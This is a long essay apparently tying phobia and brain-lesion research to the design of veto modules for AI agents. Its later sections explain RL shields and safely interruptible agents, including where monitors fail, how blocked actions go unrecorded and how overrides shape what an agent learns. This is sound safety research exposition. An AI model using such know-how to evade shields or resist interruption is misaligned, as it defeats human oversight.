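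The best international figures come from the World Mental Health Surveys, a World Health Organization project that interviewed 124,902 people in 22 countries. *The cross-national epidemiology of specific phobia in the World Mental Health Surveys* (Wardenaar, Lim and colleagues, 2017) found that 7.4% of people had experienced a specific phobia at some time in their lives, and 5.5% in the past year. The lifetime rate was 9.8% for women and 4.9% for men. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* reports that fear of animals was the most common, at 3.8%, followed by fear of blood, injections and injuries at 3.0% and fear of heights at 2.8%.

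Half of people with phobias had developed them by age eight. Judging by the lifetime and past-year rates, about three-quarters of those who had ever had a phobia still had one in the past year. That figure probably overstates how long phobias last, because adults may forget childhood fears that went away. Of those with a phobia in the past year, 18.7% reported severe impairment and only 23.1% had received any treatment.

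### Knowing that the alarm is wrong

The false alarms that the smoke-detector principle allows should end once the person sees that a monkey made the noise. But someone with a spider phobia may recognise a house spider, agree that it can't hurt them, and still be unable to stay in the room.

Knowing that the spider is harmless has little effect on the alarm. But some people with phobias overestimate the danger, so the DSM-5 asks the clinician to judge whether the fear is excessive. The DSM-IV, the older manual that the surveys used, required adults to recognise this themselves.

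### How fear spreads

Fear of one cue usually spreads to similar ones, a process psychologists call generalisation. In *Visuocortical tuning to a threat-related feature persists after extinction and consolidation*, Antov, Plog and colleagues (2020) studied this in 19 men who watched striped patterns tilted at different angles. A burst of loud noise accompanied the pattern at 45 degrees but none of the others. The men's skin conductance, a sign of arousal that rises with sweating, soon increased for neighbouring angles as well.

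In electrical recordings from the visual cortex, by contrast, the response grew for the 45-degree pattern and shrank for the patterns most like it. The visual system was therefore separating the patterns more sharply while arousal spread across them. This suggests that fear can generalise even when the brain registers the difference between two cues. The evidence is tentative because the group was small and the sharpening came and went during the session.

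Some generalisation is sensible, since a person bitten by one dog has reason to be careful around others. But it also means the person may start to avoid more harmless things.

### Avoidance and the missing correction

Mistaken fears often persist, though they should fade as harmless encounters accumulate. In the 1940s the American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed a two-factor theory that helps explain why. A cue that comes before something painful starts to produce fear through Pavlovian learning. Avoiding the cue then brings relief, which rewards the avoidance through instrumental learning. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a review of avoidance in psychosomatic medicine, describes a similar sequence and suggests that the learned avoidance helps turn useful caution into illness.

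Avoidance also keeps a person from getting the evidence that could correct the fear. Suppose a person can walk through a park or stay out, and staying out is worth 0. A typical walk is worth +2, but on the first walk a dog bites them, which is worth −10. If they always choose the option with the higher estimated value, they will never go back, and their estimate for the park will stay at −10. If they did go back and each walk was worth +2, their average would reach zero after five more walks and become positive on the sixth.

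Excessive confidence tends to correct itself. If a lucky first walk led the person to value a park at +10 when it was really worth −2, they would keep returning and learn that it was worse than they thought. Excessive fear can therefore outlast excessive confidence even if both are equally common at first. Generalisation makes the problem worse, because the person may also avoid other parks where a pleasant walk would have weakened the fear.

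Later research has complicated Mowrer's theory. If fear drives avoidance, removing the fear should end the avoidance. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, tested this prediction using danger ratings and skin conductance, and found that people kept avoiding after extinction when avoidance had little downside. Such a habit can preserve the old estimate of danger even after the person has stopped feeling afraid.

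Avoidance also depends on what an animal has learned about safety. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the theories, describes an experiment by Rescorla and LoLordo in which dogs jumped a barrier after a tone associated with shock. They held back after another tone they had learned to associate with no shock.

Avoidance doesn't always do lasting damage. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites human experiments in which extinction worked less well when people could avoid the cue during training. In its own experiment, extinction was normal in rats with a history of avoidance. Avoidance may therefore interfere with extinction mainly while the avoidance is happening. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that most human experiments on learned fear give people no way to avoid the cue, so they offer limited evidence on this point. The rat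 paper also cites evidence that patients are more willing to undergo treatment if they can rely on some safety behaviours.

Two-factor theory also assumes that a phobia begins with a painful event, but many people with phobias can't remember one. Avoidance could still keep their fear going, whatever started it.

### Why an extinguished fear can return

Most evidence suggests that extinction leaves much of the original fear memory in place. Milad and Quirk (2011) argue that the animal forms a new memory, in which the cue predicts no harm, and that this inhibits the old one. Consistent with this, Lebron (2004) describes rats with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that stopped fearing a tone within a session as quickly as other rats, but couldn't recall the next day that it was safe.

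Fear can return after extinction when an animal meets the cue in a different place, which researchers call renewal. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues taught 32 rats to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks in one chamber. The rats then heard the tone without shocks during four extinction sessions in another chamber, and their freezing declined. On the first test trial, 30 of the 32 froze more in the shock chamber than in the extinction chamber.

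The researchers tested another 32 rats in a third chamber, where they had never received a shock, and 29 froze more there than in the extinction chamber. In both experiments, renewal was about as strong whether extinction began one day or 27 days after the shocks. It was also brief. In the first experiment, the difference between the chambers had disappeared by the fourth tone.

Fear can also return with time alone, a process called spontaneous recovery. In research that Lebron describes, rats' freezing stayed low for several days after extinction but eventually returned to its original level. In the experiment by Antov and colleagues, the men's skin conductance rose again in the first two trials on the day after extinction. The rise was largest for the 55-degree pattern, which had never been paired with the noise, although the differences between patterns were not statistically reliable.

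In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 242 studies, most of which tested people about a day after extinction. They found evidence that people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which reminders of a past danger continue to cause fear, differ from healthy people in how much fear recovers. Results for anxious people were mixed. The studies' methods varied too much for the researchers to combine the results into one estimate.

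Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished fear after the harm occurs again without the cue. Milad and Quirk trace the finding to a 1975 experiment by Rescorla and Heth, in which shocks given alone after extinction restored fear of the cue. Innate fears may work differently, since a shock alone did not restore freezing in mice that had learned to ignore a looming disc.

Charles and colleagues report that researchers now generally consider extinction 10 to 15 minutes after fear learning less durable than extinction a day later. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, had found little or no return of fear when extinction immediately followed learning. This made it seem for a time that very early extinction might erase a fear, but later experiments pointed the other way.

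### How a safe place can protect a fear

Extinction can stop before it has removed the old association. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show this with a standard model of learning. Each cue has a weight, and the animal predicts harm by adding the weights of all the cues present, with any negative total counted as zero. After each trial, the weight of every cue present changes as follows:

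change in weight = λ × (outcome − prediction).

Here λ is the learning rate, and the outcome is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a tone has a weight of 1 after conditioning, and extinction takes place in a new room with a weight of 0. The animal predicts a shock of 1 but none arrives, so both weights fall by equal amounts until they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The prediction is then correct, so learning stops.

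Outside the room, the tone still has a weight of 0.5, so some fear returns. Time spent in the room without the tone doesn't change this, because the room alone also produces a prediction of zero. If the room's negative weight fades over time, the tone becomes frightening there again, which is how Paskewitz and colleagues explain spontaneous recovery.

The rats' behavior in the renewal experiments doesn't fit the simplest form of this model. If the extinction chamber had become a general sign of safety, it should also have reduced their fear of other cues. The researchers taught the rats to fear a click in another chamber, then tested their response to it in the chambers used to measure renewal. In the first experiment, the rats froze about as much at the click in the extinction chamber as in the original one. The extinction chamber apparently signalled only that the tone was harmless there.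 Paskewitz and colleagues can explain some results of this kind by giving each combination of cue and place its own weight.

Their model implies that treatment should avoid making the clinic a strong sign of safety. They also suggest that treatment may work better in surroundings like those where the fear began, because fear returns less strongly in animals when conditioning and extinction happen in the same place.

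### What exposure treatment achieves

In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly faces the feared object or situation in safe conditions, often starting with an easier version. A person afraid of spiders might first look at one in a closed jar and later let it walk across their hand. The therapy provides the harmless encounters that avoidance had prevented.

Two large analyses give rather different impressions of how well treatment works. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025) combined 375 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which usually includes exposure for phobias. It measured the average benefit over control groups in standard deviations. *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies for eight mental disorders* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) also included other psychotherapies, and estimated how many patients had their symptoms fall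 by at least half.

| Disorder | Average benefit of CBT over controls | Patients whose symptoms at least halved after psychotherapy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific phobia | More than 1.0 | 32% (23–42%) |
| Social anxiety disorder | 0.5 to 1.0 | 32% (29–37%) |
| Panic disorder | 0.5 to 1.0 | 38% (33–43%) |
| PTSD | 1.27 | 38% (33–43%) |

A treatment can have a large average benefit but a modest response rate. Suppose patients start at 60 on a fear scale with a standard deviation of 12. A benefit of one standard deviation would lower their scores by 12 points more than the control group's, but halving their symptoms would require a fall of 30 points.

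Many trials for anxiety disorders used a waiting list as the control group, and these tend to find larger effects than trials that used ordinary care. *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias*, a meta-analysis from 2008, found that even placebo treatments helped more than no treatment. Exposure helped more than placebos or other therapies, so its benefit doesn't come only from attention or the expectation of getting better.

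Treatment can be short even if the phobia has lasted for years. *Living with a phobia* (University of New South Wales, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of 67 studies with 1,758 adults and children. Both a single session of several hours and a series of shorter sessions greatly reduced fear and avoidance. In a national trial with children, Wright, Tindall and colleagues found that one session worked as well as a longer course (*One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*, 2022).

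Relapse seems less common than the animal experiments might suggest. Levy, O'Bryan and Tolin (2021) combined 17 studies of 337 patients with anxiety and related disorders and found that 14% relapsed after successful CBT. The estimate for specific phobia was 4%, but the differences between diagnoses were not statistically significant. These figures cover only people who had recovered, and *Remission in CBT for adult anxiety disorders* reports an average recovery rate of 51%. Few phobia trials have followed patients for a year or more, so the long-term relapse rate is uncertain.

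Some fear may return without a full relapse. In *The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure*, treated phobia patients had to approach the thing they feared. At follow-up they did as well as they had just after treatment, and a new setting made no detectable difference. But they reported more fear at their closest point than they had after treatment. A test that measured only distance would have missed this change.

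### What patients cannot reveal about the circuit

Clinical data can show how long false alarms last and whether treatment reduces them, but they can't identify which part of the brain went wrong. The same fear of spiders could come from an exaggerated estimate of danger, a low escape threshold, weak suppression of the alarm, or healthy circuits that never received corrective evidence.

We also can't conclude from successful treatment that a faulty inhibitory gate caused the phobia. If exposure strengthens the gate in people, as learning to ignore the disc does in healthy mice, it could relieve a phobia that had another cause.

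Brain scans can narrow the possibilities, but they also have difficulty establishing cause. *Brainwide Analysis of Functional Connectivity Patterns in Specific Phobia and Its Treatment* compared 72 people with spider phobia to 82 without a mental disorder, and scanned the phobia group again after a three-hour treatment. A difference between the groups could have existed before the phobia, or years of fear and avoidance could have produced it. A change after treatment might reflect how patients recovered rather than the original fault. *Pre-treatment functional connectivity patterns associated with variability in cognitive-behavioral therapy response* examined whether scans taken before treatment were related to its success. A relationship could help clinicians choose treatments, but it would not show which circuit caused the phobia.

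Like avoidance in phobia, a veto prevents anyone from observing that the blocked action would have been safe. If developers train the agent to avoid blocks, it may stop proposing the action, and then no further blocks will be recorded. Designers therefore need to decide which blocked actions to test in an isolated copy of the system, and judge whether those that are safe there will also be safe in ordinary use.

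## Lesion evidence on missing fear and lost restraint

A phobia is a fear response that keeps occurring without good reason. Brain damage can cause the opposite problem, in which people do dangerous or offensive things they would once have avoided. Clinicians often call this disinhibition, but two different faults can produce behaviour that looks the same. The fear response may be missing, so the person never reacts to the danger. Or the person may still notice the danger, or know the rule, but not be held back by it.

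### A woman without a working amygdala

The best-known case of missing fear is S.M., an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease. This rare genetic condition destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain but left her with normal intelligence, memory, language and perception. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) describe trying to frighten her when she was 44.

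S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But in a pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite. She also reached for a tarantula, but someone stopped her. When the researchers asked why, she said she was curious.

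In a haunted house, she led five strangers through the dark corridors and poked one of the actors in the head. Her fear rating stayed at 0. Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear, although she said most people would find them scary. Other clips made her laugh or shout in disgust, so she could still feel other emotions.

Outside the tests, people had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty in detecting threats contributed to these events, though she also lived in a poor area with high crime.

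On their account, S.M.'s cortex can still recognise a snake and her hypothalamus and brainstem can still produce a fear response, but without the amygdala, recognising the snake no longer triggers that response. The researchers didn't measure her heart rate or sweating in these tests or show her a looming disc, so we don't know from them whether the direct route from the colliculus to the periaqueductal gray (PAG) could still make her flinch or run.

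S.M. is poor at recognising fear in faces, perhaps partly because of how she gathers evidence. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that she did much better when they told her to look at the eyes. In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concludes that people can feel and perceive fear without an amygdala. Barrett suggests that the amygdala's neurons help an animal learn about threats and rewards in context.

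### Panic without an amygdala

Feinstein and colleagues predicted in 2011 that a danger inside the body could still frighten S.M., because the brainstem would detect it directly. They then tested S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage. Each took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating.

University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three patients panicked. They gasped, their heart rates rose and they tried to tear off their masks. Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. If both groups had been equally likely to panic, there would have been only about a 4% chance that all three patients were among the six people who did. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because two of the patients were identical twins.

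The result suggests the brain has several alarms with separate sensors. Signs of an outside threat reach the amygdala from the eyes and ears, while carbon dioxide changes the chemistry of the blood and brain. The researchers thought the brainstem, the insular cortex or the diencephalon, which includes the hypothalamus, might detect that change.

The separation isn't complete. John Wemmie, the study's senior author, had found in mice that the amygdala can detect carbon dioxide, so he was surprised that the patients panicked. *The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked* (2020) reports a later experiment in which mice with similar damage froze less in 10% carbon dioxide than undamaged mice, but also began to jump, which the undamaged mice did not. The amygdala may therefore promote freezing and restrain panic.

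The patients also lacked the fear that normally comes before a threat. Many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat, and their hearts beat faster, just before they inhaled the gas. The patients showed neither response, even though they panicked seconds later.

Patients with amygdala damage showed a similar difference between caution and escape in a computer game with a virtual predator. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, two patients spent less time in the safe place than healthy players as each round went on, and they kept closer to the predator. But they escaped about as fast as the healthy players. They collected more tokens but finished with about as many, presumably because the predator caught them more often. Their estimates of the danger were no lower than other people's, so ignorance of the risk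 doesn't explain their boldness.

An AI agent's veto module could also use more than one kind of sensor. One detector might check each proposed command while another monitors the number of stored files for a sudden drop. The file monitor could catch a deletion that the command detector missed, though only after some files were gone. It could also serve as a backup if the command detector received bad data, a problem that has misled automatic systems in aircraft.

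### Rats beside a robot predator

Animal experiments let researchers compare behaviour before and after a lesion. June-Seek Choi and Jeansok Kim trained hungry male rats to leave a nest and collect food from an open area. They then added a robot shaped like an alligator, about twice the size of a rat. The robot lunged about 23 centimetres and snapped its jaws whenever a rat came near the food, according to the University of Washington's *Neuroscience of instinct* (2010).

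Normal rats ran back to the nest, froze for a moment and then tried again cautiously. Most learned to collect a pellet 25 centimetres from the nest, which they could reach without crossing the robot's path. None collected a pellet about 76 centimetres away, near the robot. After Choi and Kim damaged the amygdala, the rats ran straight to food near the robot and barely flinched when it lunged.

Temporarily inactivating the amygdala with the drug muscimol had the same effect, which makes it less likely that long-term changes after the damage were responsible. Bicuculline, a drug that increases neural activity, had the opposite effect, leaving rats too frightened to collect food even at a safe distance. In the cost rule's terms, changing the activity of one region could cause either missed dangers or false alarms.

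The amygdala may do something more complicated than detect the robot and trigger fear. *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision* notes that later recordings from its basolateral part don't fit that explanation. The amygdala can also influence foraging in subtler ways than triggering flight. In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, rats usually chose chocolate pellets, but they shifted towards plain food when approaching the chocolate made the robot lunge. They kept foraging, so the threat biased their choice of food.

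Outside dangers can also affect a rat without the amygdala. Earnest Kim and colleagues kept rats for long periods in an enclosure where they risked random shocks whenever they entered certain areas for food. Amygdala damage did not remove their fear of the dangerous place, although signals from the amygdala affected their choices about feeding. The lack of fear in the rats near the robot therefore doesn't show that every fear response to outside danger depends on the amygdala.

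### When only part of the amygdala is damaged

Damage to the basolateral amygdala alone can make people more responsive to threat. Several studies have tested a group of South Africans whose Urbach-Wiethe disease damaged that area on both sides but spared the central amygdala. In several tasks, they were unusually vigilant for threatening faces and bodies, even when an image appeared too briefly for them to notice. NEJM Clinician describes a comparison of five women with this damage and 16 healthy women, and notes that the disease often occurs with anxiety and panic disorders.

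This vigilance can interfere with another task. In *The role of human basolateral amygdala in ambiguous social threat perception*, de Gelder, Terburg and Morgan asked people to judge facial expressions while a threatening body was also visible. People with basolateral damage had great difficulty ignoring the body, which was irrelevant to the task.

Terburg and colleagues tested how five people from this group prepared to escape. A picture on a screen could suddenly grow, and pressing a button in time prevented an electric shock. The picture's starting size showed whether escape would be easy, difficult or impossible. While people waited, a burst of noise made them blink, and the researchers measured how much the threat strengthened this startle reflex.

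In 14 healthy people, the threat strengthened the reflex less when escape was difficult than when it was impossible. This makes sense because passive defences interfere with a quick response. In the patients, the reflex was about as strong in both cases. A brain scan during a similar task also showed unusually high activity in the patients' pons, a part of the brainstem that helps produce the startle reflex.

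The human test couldn't show whether the patients were worse at escaping, because the computer adjusted its speed until everyone escaped about half of the difficult attacks. The evidence for failed escape comes from the companion experiment, in which rats with a silenced basolateral amygdala froze instead of running. This happened when a warning tone lasted one second but not when it lasted 15. The rats still recognised the warning and knew how to escape, but they couldn't suppress freezing quickly enough.

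Terburg and colleagues explain the contrast with S.M. by the extent of the damage. S.M. has lost both the basolateral and the central amygdala, so hardly any information can pass through the amygdala. In the South African patients, the central part still works but without its usual regulation by the basolateral part. Partial damage to an alarm can therefore make it too sensitive or cause it to trigger the wrong defence, whereas complete damage stops it from going off at all.

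### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can change people's conduct without removing their knowledge of how to behave. A famous early case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through his head, and people who knew him said his character had changed. *Understanding Emotions* reports that a reconstruction from his skull placed the worst damage in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex. More recent work suggests that the bar also damaged connections in the front of the temporal lobes and the amygdala, so his case can't show the effect of losing the prefrontal region alone.

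A modern patient known as E.V.R. provides better evidence. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described how he had become unable to manage his life after surgeons removed a tumour from this part of his brain. He still scored very highly on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt and couldn't keep a job. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him written social problems. He could suggest reasonable responses, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as other people. In these tests he only had to describe what someone could do, without choosing and acting as he had to in ordinary life.

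Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia can produce a similar gap between knowledge and conduct. This progressive disease of the frontal and temporal lobes often begins with tactless or impulsive behaviour, apathy, or a loss of sympathy for others. In 2005 Mario Mendez and colleagues compared 28 people with frontotemporal dementia to 28 with Alzheimer's disease. Sixteen of the people with frontotemporal dementia had shown antisocial behaviour, such as traffic violations, assaults and unwanted sexual advances, compared with two of those with Alzheimer's. In interviews, the 16 knew that what they had done was wrong and said they regretted it, but they showed little concern about the consequences.

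These interviews can't show that a working alarm went off before each act. Someone who says afterwards that theft is wrong may have felt nothing while stealing. The disease can also impair knowledge itself. Roland Zahn and colleagues found in 2009 that some patients had trouble understanding social concepts, such as the meaning of "polite", when the disease affected the front of the right temporal lobe.

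S.M. also knew that snakes could be dangerous and said that she avoided them. A gap between what someone says and does therefore can't show whether they lack fear or have lost restraint, so researchers also have to measure fear.

### The Iowa gambling task

The Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994, allows such a measurement. People choose 100 cards from four decks. Each card in the two bad decks wins $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. Each card in the two good decks wins only $50, but losses total $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250.

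Healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the bad ones. In a later version, some of these patients could explain which decks were bad but still chose from them. People with amygdala damage also fail to learn to avoid the bad decks, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and McNally (2015) note in introducing their experiments on punishment in rats.

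In 1999 Bechara and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage had a normal sweating response when they lost money, while those with amygdala damage did not. Neither group developed the sweating response that healthy people had *before* choosing from a bad deck. The ventromedial patients thus reacted to punishment when it came but didn't use it to produce an early warning. This only partly fits "the alarm works but no longer restrains", because the alarm about the next choice was missing.

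The main criticism of the task is that people can fail it for other reasons. In the standard order of cards, the bad decks look better at first, so players learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the heavy losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people. The patients may have struggled with the original task because they had trouble reversing what they had learned.

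Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked people more detailed questions during the task and found that those who chose well could usually say enough about the decks to explain their choices. This challenged another conclusion from the task, Bechara and colleagues' claim that bodily warnings guide healthy people to the good decks before they consciously know which are better. The skin responses may still matter, but the task doesn't show that good choices depend on unconscious bodily warnings.

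### What a double dissociation can show

Suppose brain damage makes a patient fail one test but pass another. The tests may depend on different parts of the brain, or the failed test may just be harder. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, difficulty is a poor explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

S.M. took part in a well-known study that Bechara and colleagues published in 1995. Participants saw coloured slides, and a loud horn followed one of the colours. The researchers measured whether that colour came to produce a skin response, then asked participants which colour had come before the horn.

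| Damaged area | Skin response to the warning colour | Could name the warning colour |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala (S.M.) | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The bodily response and the memory of the facts could therefore fail separately. The third patient's results also fit the idea that each ability depends on its own region.

Restraint that follows an alarm depends on that alarm, so damage to the two should produce a different pattern. Losing the alarm should remove both, while losing the restraint should leave the alarm working. Skin responses to losses in the gambling task roughly follow this pattern.

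A double dissociation doesn't prove that a system is made of separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut analysed an artificial neural network that read words without such modules. Depending on where it was damaged, the network could become worse at reading either concrete or abstract words. Plaut also found that equally severe damage could have quite different effects by chance, which is a particular problem when the evidence comes from single patients.

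### How much a few patients can show

The human evidence on amygdala damage comes from very few people, some of whom appear in several studies. Terburg and colleagues' five patients had taken part in the group's earlier research, so the papers on vigilance and escape aren't fully independent. *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception* also reports scans of five people with amygdala damage, and of 12 healthy people. The patients had less activity than normal at the tip of the temporal lobe and more in parts of the prefrontal cortex. The damage could have caused the extra activity directly, or the brain could have been compensating for the damage.

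Similar brain damage can have very different effects when other areas compensate for it. In *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*, Becker, Mihov and colleagues compared identical twins with almost equal amygdala damage. One recognised fearful faces about as well as healthy people, while the other got about 92% of them wrong. The first twin also had stronger activity than healthy people in cortical areas involved in observing and imitating actions. Becker and colleagues think these areas had taken over some of the amygdala's functions.

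A researcher who had studied only one of the twins could have misjudged what the amygdala does. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally.

The age at which the damage occurs may also matter. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* notes that people who suffer amygdala damage later in life can recognise fearful faces, unlike S.M., whose damage began early. One explanation is that the amygdala helps people learn what fear looks like but is less important once they know. Similarly, mice need their higher visual areas to learn to ignore a disc, but not to keep ignoring it.

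### Disabling each module in turn

Engineers can look for the same patterns in a veto module by switching off one part at a time in an isolated copy of the system. Suppose the module has one detector for destructive deletions, another for leaks of private data, and a blocking step that acts on alarms from both. The engineers would send the same dangerous commands in each test and record alarms separately from blocks. If the parts work as intended, the results should be:

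| Part switched off | Alarm for deletions | Deletions blocked | Alarm for leaks | Leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion detector | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leak detector | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blocking step | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Disabling each detector in turn should produce a double dissociation. If the blocking step is disabled instead, both detectors still raise alarms, but nothing stops the commands. Engineers who recorded only blocked commands could mistake this fault for a failure of both detectors.

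Switching off a detector may also make no difference, either because another part is compensating or because the detector never contributed anything. Switching off parts in pairs can help distinguish these explanations, but the number of pairs grows from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten.

The results also depend on whether the rest of the system has had time to adapt. Switching off a detector just before a test resembles temporarily silencing a brain region in a rat, and shows how much the system relies on that detector. Retraining the policy without the detector is more like early brain damage, because the policy may learn to avoid the danger on its own or to exploit the detector's absence.

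Every test should include harmless commands, since losing one part of an alarm can make the rest more sensitive. Engineers should also test partial faults, such as giving a detector an old record of the files it protects. A detector that still raises alarms, but about the wrong things, may be harder to recognize as faulty than one that is completely off.

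## Experiments with learning agents that are overridden or made fearful

When a veto module overrides an agent during training, the overrides can change what the agent learns, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a finished agent. Most research on this uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn the most. Some researchers have added a separate component that stops dangerous actions, while others have built what they call fear into the learning process.

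### Building a shield from a safety rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes learning agents equipped with a shield, a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a formal rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of how the agent's surroundings can behave.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve while learning which water levels use the least energy. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

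The engineers build the shield in four steps:

1. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level is below 100 at every moment.
2. They turn the rule into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the rule still holds. A second automaton describes what the surroundings can do after each action, without giving probabilities.
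3. They combine the two into a game. The environment chooses what happens next within the limits of the model, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken.
4. They find the winning region W, which contains every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

If the game is in state g and the latest observation is l, the shield allows an action a only when

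δ(g, l, a) is in W,

where δ gives the next state of the game.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield won't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and bring the level to 100. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the action and detect the problem too late to prevent it.

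### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield guarantees correctness, meaning the agent never breaks the rule, and minimum interference, meaning the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both properties hold however badly the agent has learned so far.

They also depend on the model. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank. The shield's construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so nothing requires the shield to block actions after one. Engineers would need a separate alarm for these departures.

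Minimum interference doesn't guarantee few false alarms either. The model contains no probabilities, so the shield treats a one-in-a-million overflow like a likely one. In terms of the cost rule, its threshold is zero. A zero threshold suits a harm that nobody would accept whatever the benefit, provided someone can define it. An engineer can define an overflowing tank exactly, but there is no obvious way to formalize a rule such as "never delete files that the user wants to keep". Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach.

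More recent research has extended the kinds of rule that a shield can enforce. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields for already trained policies, which it treats as black boxes. Its rules can require something to keep happening, such as a robot returning to its charger. Such rules are useful because an agent can often satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. The shields can also adapt when the goals or conditions change, whereas methods that build the rules into training have to produce a new policy.

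### Shielding during training and after it

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by checking its choice and replacing it if it is unsafe. A shield that acts afterwards can protect a policy that has already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield.

If the agent is still learning, the developers have to decide what it should learn about an action the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two options. One gives the proposed action a penalty, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will never propose it. The other gives it the reward the safe replacement earned, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. In both cases, the shield therefore has to stay on after training.

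The researchers tested shields in simulated mazes, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded agents never broke the safety rules, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Shielding also sped up learning in most of the tests, partly because the agent learned about both the proposed action and its replacement from each correction. In *Seaquest*, shielding made no difference to the score.

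Penalties had a drawback in the larger maze, where the agents that received them settled on worse paths. The only agent to find the best path received no penalties and could submit three actions in order of preference. The shield carried out the first safe one, so the agent could still act on its second or third choice if its first was unsafe.

The researchers didn't report removing a shield after training, so their results show that shielded agents can learn safely, but not how much of the danger the trained policies could avoid without one.

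### How an override changes what an agent learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for ways to let people interrupt an agent during training without teaching it to resist or prevent interruptions. They showed that interruptions don't affect the behavior an agent learns with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, but do affect what it learns with another algorithm, Sarsa, unless researchers modify it.

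Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to many other kinds of override. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and that action always runs. Langlois and Everitt added a function,

P(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a actually runs. The function can represent a shield, a person with a stop button or a damaged motor. It can also represent a supervisor who examines the whole policy before letting the agent act.

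A simple example shows why the choice of algorithm matters. An agent at a fork can take a safe route, which gives a reward of 6, or a risky one. Partway along the risky route, it must choose between continuing, which gives a reward of 10, and stopping, which gives none. Half the time, an override replaces "continue" with "stop".

Q-learning values the risky route by the best action available at the next step:

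value of risky route = max(10, 0) = 10.

Sarsa uses the actions that actually run there:

value of risky route = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The Q-learning agent keeps choosing the risky route, although it earns only 5 per trip on average. The Sarsa agent switches to the safe route and earns 6. If the override cancels a share q of the trips, Sarsa values the risky route at 10(1 − q), so it switches once q is above 40%, while Q-learning doesn't switch at any q.

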